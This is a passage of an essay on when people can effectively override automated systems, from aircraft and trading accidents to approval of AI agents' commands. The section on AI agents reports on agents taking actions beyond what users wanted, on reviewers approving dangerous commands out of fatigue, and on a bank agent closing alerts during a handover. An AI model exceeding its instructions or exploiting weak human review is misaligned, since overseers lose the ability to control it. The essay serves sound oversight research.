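In the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, so the pilots had to find one fault among several alarms, most of which indicated other problems. The checklist they needed was for a "runaway" tailplane, but this tailplane moved for nine seconds, stopped when they trimmed and started again later. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

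On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same problem after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* gives the tailplane's position at each stage. A lower number means a more nose-down position.

| Event | Tailplane position afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Before the first MCAS command | 4.6 |
| First command, lasting nine seconds | 2.1 |
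| The captain trims up a little; second command | 0.4 |
| The captain trims up for longer | 2.3 |
| The crew uses the cutout switches; a third command has no effect | 2.3 |
| Both pilots pull on their columns for two and a half minutes | 2.1 |
| Two short inputs with the thumb switch | 2.3 |
| Fourth command, lasting about five seconds | 1.0 |

The crew found the right switches, and the cutout blocked MCAS's third command. But it also disconnected the thumb switches while the tailplane was still well short of its original position, so the crew could only move it with a hand wheel. The engines were at take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating, and the Ethiopian investigators concluded that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and time. Later electric trim inputs suggest that someone switched the system back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The aircraft crashed, killing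 all 157 people on board.

The official report attributes the crash to MCAS. The NTSB and the French bureau BEA objected that the crew could have done more, by trimming fully before using the cutout and by reducing thrust. Boeing had warned in a bulletin after the first crash that pilots had to counteract the system's commands completely. The criticism is reasonable, but designers shouldn't rely on an override that works only after another step, while the stick is shaking and the speed readings disagree.

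### A weaker MCAS

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed what MCAS could do.

| | Original | Redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | One | Two; MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| After the pilot uses the thumb switch | Another full command five seconds later | At most the unused part of the first command |
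| Total movement | No cap on repeated commands | One command, at most 2.5°, until the angle of attack has fallen again |
| Control with the column | Repeated commands could overpower it | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose |

The FAA also required that the aircraft remain safe to fly after a foreseeable failure of the tailplane system, even if the crew were slow to carry out an emergency procedure. This is the most important change because it makes a late override survivable. With only two sensors, the software can't identify the faulty one, so it switches MCAS off when they disagree. This is safe because the aircraft handles normally without MCAS in ordinary flight. The comparison would not detect two sensors that failed in the same way, as the frozen ones on the Lufthansa aircraft did, but the cap would still limit the damage.

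### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the other aircraft and picks opposite manoeuvres for the two crews. The times come from the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

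| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| Shortly after | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; his colleague answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
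| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller reports the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The collision killed all 71 people in the two aircraft, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident bureau. The controller was working alone at two screens about three metres apart. Technicians had taken his visual conflict alert and main telephone line out of service for maintenance. A colleague in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to phone him.

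If both crews had followed TCAS at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would have been about 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because both descended. When the Tupolev's crew overrode TCAS, neither they nor the controller knew that the Boeing's crew was already carrying out its part of the TCAS plan, which only worked if both crews followed it.

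The Tupolev crew's choice was consistent with their manual, which treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The Boeing crew had a clear instruction to follow TCAS. Each manual could seem sensible on its own, but both crews needed to follow the same rule.

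There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a Japan Air Lines 747 descended on a controller's instruction while TCAS was instructing it to climb, and another airliner was descending as TCAS had instructed. The crews saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden evasive dive seriously injured nine people. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), which was in preparation when the Überlingen collision happened, describes another case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of TCAS's and urges all crews to follow TCAS. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that international rules rank TCAS above the controller, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later made that change.

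### Taking control at the last moment

Since 2014, the US Air Force has been fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control to prevent a crash into the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system waits as long as it can before taking over. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 150 metres a second and needs 400 metres of height to recover. At 1,000 metres, it has (1,000 − 400) / 150, or 4 seconds, before recovery becomes impossible. If the system acts with 1.5 seconds left, it takes over at 625 metres. A conscious pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with someone who is flying low on purpose. If it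 acted with 4 seconds left, it would interrupt many intentional dives, and pilots would probably switch it off.

The pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the stick. This veto arrangement suits the situation well because a pilot who doesn't respond is probably unconscious or disoriented. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the automatic system began pulling the aircraft out before the student regained consciousness. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

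Acting so late leaves no time for a second attempt if the map is wrong or the recovery fails. Acting this late would be a bad rule for a system that needs a person to respond. It works here because the machine can do the whole manoeuvre itself, the manoeuvre is always much the same, and an unnecessary pull-up seldom does harm.

### Who should win

The 737 MAX crews should have been able to override MCAS. They had a second set of instruments with correct readings, and nobody outside the aircraft was relying on what MCAS did next. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction should not have overridden TCAS, because another crew was relying on the Tupolev to climb and the controller had less information than the two TCAS units. The F-16 pilot should be able to override the automation while conscious, and the switch lets him do so.

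A designer should therefore give the final decision to whoever has the better current information and can still act on it. If other people or machines have already acted on one side's plan, that plan should normally take priority. Trials are the way to find out how often people are right when they override a machine. But everyone involved has to know beforehand which side takes priority, because 36 seconds before a collision is too late to discuss it.

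### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its order router began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm had no procedure for halting it. The table follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

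| Date or time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers and misses the last |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending staff e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", 97 in all before the market opens |
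| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and customers' orders activate Power Peg on the eighth server |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff search for the cause while the router keeps trading |

The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on the old function, which no longer had its counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, and lost over $460 million.

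The staff then made the fault worse by trying to correct the system while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. If they had first disconnected the router from the market, a wrong diagnosis would have delayed the repair but cost hardly any money.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown steadily, using a rehearsed stop procedure to disconnect the router after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million. The true saving is uncertain because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

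Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the router exceeded that limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them.

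The firm had also had a cheaper warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and changed a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send out bad orders in the same way.

### What trading rules require

Knight's $12 million settlement was the first enforcement action under the US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which dates from 2010, according to the SEC (2013). The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

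SEC Rule 15c3-5 doesn't explicitly require a kill switch, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. The lessons listed in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, include controls that stop a system when it behaves abnormally.

Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firms must also have pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages, and a throttle that stops a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff re-enables it. Real-time alerts must go out within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Trading venues must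 also have kill functions.

The pre-trade limits matter most against a fault like Knight's. The router built up about $12 million in positions every five seconds on average, so even an alert that arrived on time would have come after positions had reached six times the $2 million limit. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, and cancelling waiting orders does little if the system keeps sending new ones, so a firm has to block new orders as well.

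Stopping everything can also be risky. If a firm's system is stopped after it buys shares on one exchange but before it sells a matching contract on another, the firm is left with only half of the trade. The stop procedure should therefore specify who will deal with the remaining positions and how.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 extends the idea of a stop button to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

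- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The safe-state requirement is the best part of this list because it rules out a button that only cuts the power to the canal lock. The article also requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

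The obligations were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in the National Law Review, reports the new dates. Article 14 largely doesn't apply to aircraft and cars, which the Act leaves to their own safety legislation. Share-trading software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

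Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a system must halt, how long a person must have to intervene or what share of people must succeed. A provider could equip a system that does its damage in ten seconds with a stop button that takes a minute to work. An authority could object that such oversight isn't "effective", but the provider would have had no number to design to. Until standards or court decisions supply one, a provider can write down its own time budget, including the time the machine needs to stop, and test whether operators meet it.

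Meeting the requirement also depends on the employer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that sorted job seekers in Poland into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): operators need a means to intervene, the relevant information, real power to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 deals mainly with the first two. The Polish advisers could select a different group, but in practice they lacked the power to do so when it might anger a manager.

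### A checklist

| Check | Case |
| --- | --- |
| Can the person on duty stop the whole system before finding the cause? | Knight's staff searched for 45 minutes while the router traded |
| Do limits block actions automatically, or only appear on a screen? | Knight's $2 million limit blocked nothing |
| Does an override last until the person releases it? | MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots let go |
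| Is the total effect of repeated actions small enough to survive a late override? | The redesigned MCAS can give only one command per event |
| Does the person keep the tools needed after the override? | The cutout on Ethiopian 302 also disabled the electric trim |
| Have trials included every alarm that the fault would set off? | Boeing's simulator tests left out the failed sensor |
| Can the operator quickly switch off a hard limit that relies on false data? | The Lufthansa crew had to turn off part of the air data system |
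| Does everyone follow the same rule about who wins? | The two crews at Überlingen had different manuals |
| Does the machine leave a capable person alone for as long as it safely can? | The F-16 system acts only just before recovery becomes impossible |
| Do managers accept overrides? | Some Polish job advisers were not allowed to use theirs |
| Has someone specified how fast the stop must be? | Article 14 leaves this to the designer |

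## Testing whether people intervene when they should

A stop button that is well placed and works immediately still prevents nothing if nobody presses it at the right moment. Designers need to test people along with the machine to find out whether they press it when they should.

In a hospital laboratory, software decides whether each blood sample is fit to analyse. A technician then has 20 seconds to reverse the decision before a robot arm moves the tube. She can err by failing to reverse a wrong decision (a *missed override*) or by reversing a correct one (a *false override*).

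Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions in each shift and gets 50 of them wrong.

| | Software wrong (50) | Software right (950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day technician overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Day technician lets it stand | 10 | 940 |
| Night technician overrides | 5 | 45 |
| Night technician lets it stand | 45 | 905 |

Both technicians override 50 decisions, so a manager who sees only their 5% override rate can't tell them apart. Without any overrides, the system would make 50 errors. The day technician misses 10 of these and overrides 10 correct decisions, which leaves 20 errors. The night technician misses 45 and overrides 45 correct decisions, which leaves 90 errors, more than if she had never intervened.

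The day technician can become harmful too, if the software improves. Suppose it now gets only 5 decisions in 1,000 wrong and she keeps her habits. She catches 4 of the 5 but wrongly reverses about 10 others, so the number of errors rises from 5 to about 11. If both errors cost the same, a person improves the results only when

(share of decisions that are wrong) × (share of those caught) > (share that are right) × (share of those wrongly reversed).

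If the loss that a correct override avoids differs from the loss that a false one causes, the designer multiplies the left side by the loss avoided and the right side by the loss caused.

### Checking a machine against the clock

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested how time pressure affects people who get such advice. Participants screened X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each. Some worked alone, and others got advice from a system with high or low reliability.

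Having less time made people's decisions worse when they worked alone or saw the machine's advice before inspecting the image, but not when they saw the advice after their own inspection. This supports the remedy that Holmberg and colleagues discussed, in which people commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's advice. But in most conditions, the person and the machine together still did worse than the machine alone. Trained airport screeners might do better than people in a laboratory, but a designer would have to show that they do.

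People may also fail to correct the errors that matter most. In 2021 Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary, reports that students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points.

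The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did correct a large one. So oversight made people more willing to use a tool but worsened its results. However, the students had no special knowledge of the people in the profiles. A technician who can see a clot that the camera missed has a better chance of improving on the software.

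### Overriding drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about drug doses and combinations that look dangerous. Doctors can override most of these alerts. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

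In a study by Wong and colleagues, included in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 1,000 alerts, doctors appropriately overrode about 826, inappropriately overrode 104 and heeded 70, so at most 174 deserved attention. The high override rate is better evidence of a problem with the alerts than with the doctors, although the 104 inappropriate overrides may still have put patients at risk.

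*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers then sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of these appropriate. Some of the other overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Because the sample contained only overrides, it can't show how often prescribers gave up a useful drug because of a needless warning.

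The word "override" can also mislead, because a doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about three in five overrides followed the software's advice.

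Making overrides harder mostly removes the careless ones. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger, before they could override a drug interaction alert. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These doctors knew the danger, but the override rate doesn't show whether they were right.

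### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at incoming missiles automatically unless its crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were its target. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and neglected false alarms.

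On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system reported a ballistic missile while the launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew's problem was more the lack of a clear warning that a veto was needed than having only a few seconds to veto.

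The US Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot misclassified one sortie in 10,000, its crews would see about four friendly aircraft labeled as missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, counted 11 engagements by American batteries, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, a crew that always trusts the system will eventually kill people on its own side. We can't calculate from these engagements how often crews failed to intervene when they should have, because the count leaves out every occasion on which a crew correctly held fire.

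### Approving what AI agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, since a careful user would also accept nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless.

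Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

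This is plausible, but all these figures come from the company itself, and interruptions have the same weakness as any override rate. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave.

Planting an error gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

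Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that can block commands, stopped 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and missed 6 that they stopped, so using both would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have refused harmless ones.

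In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged then that the classifier was arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Independent researchers have measured both kinds of error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, but several steps earlier it copied raw invoice data into the report. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of approval screen and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

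| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

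People who saw the full log approved about two fifths fewer violations than those who saw only a short description, but their median time was more than twice as long and they refused slightly more harmless requests. With a 20-second limit, most of them would have run out of time. It is uncertain whether rearranging the facts helps. After statistical adjustment, approval of violations was 7.9 percentage points lower with the rearranged screen than with the log, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

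Real reviewers also see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, and rare errors are easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for an object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 of the 113 participants approve or refuse every action in an agent's simulated day. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. Among the actions that went beyond the task, only 20.6% of these participants approved a public post about the user's trip, but 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many users would be glad of that call, so it's debatable whether approving it was an error. Testers therefore have to define what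 counts as a wrong decision before the test begins.

Participants reported a high sense of control in all three of Yan's designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so a questionnaire cannot replace a test with planted errors. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Given the other studies' findings, the 47.7% figure is probably too high.

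Some reviewers had no real chance to intervene. Human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't reveal what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file may contain any code.

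### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued, drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan for public review.

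Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in automated systems have several roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating those affected with dignity, or slowing a process down. They think a law should specify which role it wants a person to fill. On this view, someone who rarely catches an error may still be worth having. Sterz and colleagues, whose four conditions for effective oversight the EU's data protection supervisor adopted, argue that when reviewers fail because they lack information or the power to act, this doesn't show that well-supported reviewers would fail too.

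Both replies are reasonable, but they help less when time is short. A technician with 20 seconds can't explain a decision to a patient, and she may not be able to slow the process down. Meeting the four conditions makes good oversight possible but doesn't show that it happens. Green's demand for evidence is therefore hard to avoid here, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight, gives providers a reason to collect it.

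### A test programme

The most direct evidence comes from planted errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on agents in banks and similar firms, suggests inserting wrong but harmless proposals into a reviewer's normal work and blocking them before they take effect. The laboratory could show the technician an archived picture of a spoiled sample, marked as fit. It should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious, because otherwise a technician who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

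Staff should know that the laboratory runs such tests, but not when, because a person who expects an error at a particular time will look for one. If a missed error could hurt someone, the laboratory should run the test in a simulator or add a separate safeguard that stops the action.

The workload should also be realistic. Anthropic's testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 requests, so a ten-minute trial with a fresh reviewer would have greatly overstated how well they performed. The laboratory should run drills late in the night shift, with the phone ringing and a queue of samples, and keep planted errors about as rare as real ones.

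Handovers need other measures, because the system asks for help and the question is how well the person takes over. Hsu and colleagues list six for financial agents but don't report results or set pass marks. Suppose a bank's agent closes minor alerts about suspicious trades and must pass on any that involve a restricted share. A series of drills might produce these results:

| Measure | What it records | Example |
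| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger accuracy | Whether the agent asks when it should, and only then | It passed on 18 of 20 planted cases, and made 6 needless requests |
| Time to acknowledgement | From the request to the person's first response | 40 seconds on average |
| Time to competent control | From the request until the person is handling the case properly | 6 minutes on average |
| Information transferred | How much of what the person needs has reached them | Analysts could state 4 of 5 key facts |
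| State preservation | Whether work in progress survives the handover | The notes survived, but the search results didn't |
| Actions during the delay | What the agent does before the person has control | It closed 12 related alerts |

The 40-second figure alone would make the handover look better than it was, because the analysts needed nine times as long to get the case under control. In the meantime, the agent closed alerts that they might have wanted to keep open, when it should have stopped working on related alerts as soon as it asked for help. "Competent control" also needs a definition before the drill. Here it could mean that the analyst has opened the right client's trades and frozen the related alerts. The same gap between taking over and having control appears in cars, where drivers take hold of the wheel long before they steer steadily.

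### How many trials are enough

If a person misses a share p of wrong decisions, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, 300 trials produce no misses only 4.9% of the time. A designer who sees none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. After 60 trials without a miss, the designer can say only, with the same confidence, that it is below about 5%. The table gives the number of trials needed for each claim.

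| To show a miss rate below | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The designer has to set the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps testing after each miss until the overall result looks good enough will eventually pass a system that should fail.

These numbers also require independent trials. Running 30 trials with each of ten people isn't equivalent to running one with each of 300, because a careless person will miss several errors and a careful one hardly any. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 77, so observing no misses supports a miss rate below about 4%. Hossain and colleagues likewise avoided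 treating their 960 decisions as independent.

Planting enough errors takes time. If each of ten technicians gets one planted error per shift, 300 trials take 30 shifts. Giving each technician ten per shift would cut that to three shifts, but the technicians would soon be looking out for them. The result also covers only errors like the planted ones, so technicians who spot 300 obviously spoiled samples may still miss a subtle one.

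### What to log

Logs from normal work can fill some of the gaps between drills. For each decision, the system should record:

- what it proposed and exactly what the person saw
- when the request appeared, when the person first responded and when their action took effect
- the deadline, and how much time was left when the request reached the screen
- how many requests were waiting, and how many the person had already answered in that shift
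- whether the person approved, changed or refused the proposal, or the default action took over
- whether the decision later turned out to be right

The last item is the hardest to get, but it is also the most useful because nobody can fill in the two-by-two table without it. The laboratory could have a second technician re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody overrode.

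Response times can reveal approvals that involved no review. If a request contains 60 words and a person reads four words a second, reading it takes 15 seconds, so someone who approves it after two seconds has not read it all. They may still have recognised a familiar command, so the log is only grounds for suspicion, and only a planted error can settle whether such quick approvals involve any review. If the logs suggest that people approve an agent's actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would have the bank classify the agent as one that works alone until it asks for help, whatever its settings require.

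### Who gets the blame

The same logs can help protect or convict an operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human for a failure that person had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

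Cruise came close to this when it prepared an explanation for regulators that cited the remote staff's "minor collision" label, even though the label came too late to have caused the dragging. The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Watching the road was her job, so some of the blame was fair, but the car had not warned her in time and Uber had supervised its operators poorly.

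Investigators can judge an operator more fairly by drill results than by hindsight. If only 2 of 60 trained people stopped the machine in the same situation, the operator who failed did what almost anyone would have done, and the fault lies with whoever relied on a person at that point. If 58 of 60 succeeded, investigators have good reason to ask what was different this time. They should still check the log before blaming the operator, because the request may have arrived two seconds before the deadline, while people in the drill had ten.
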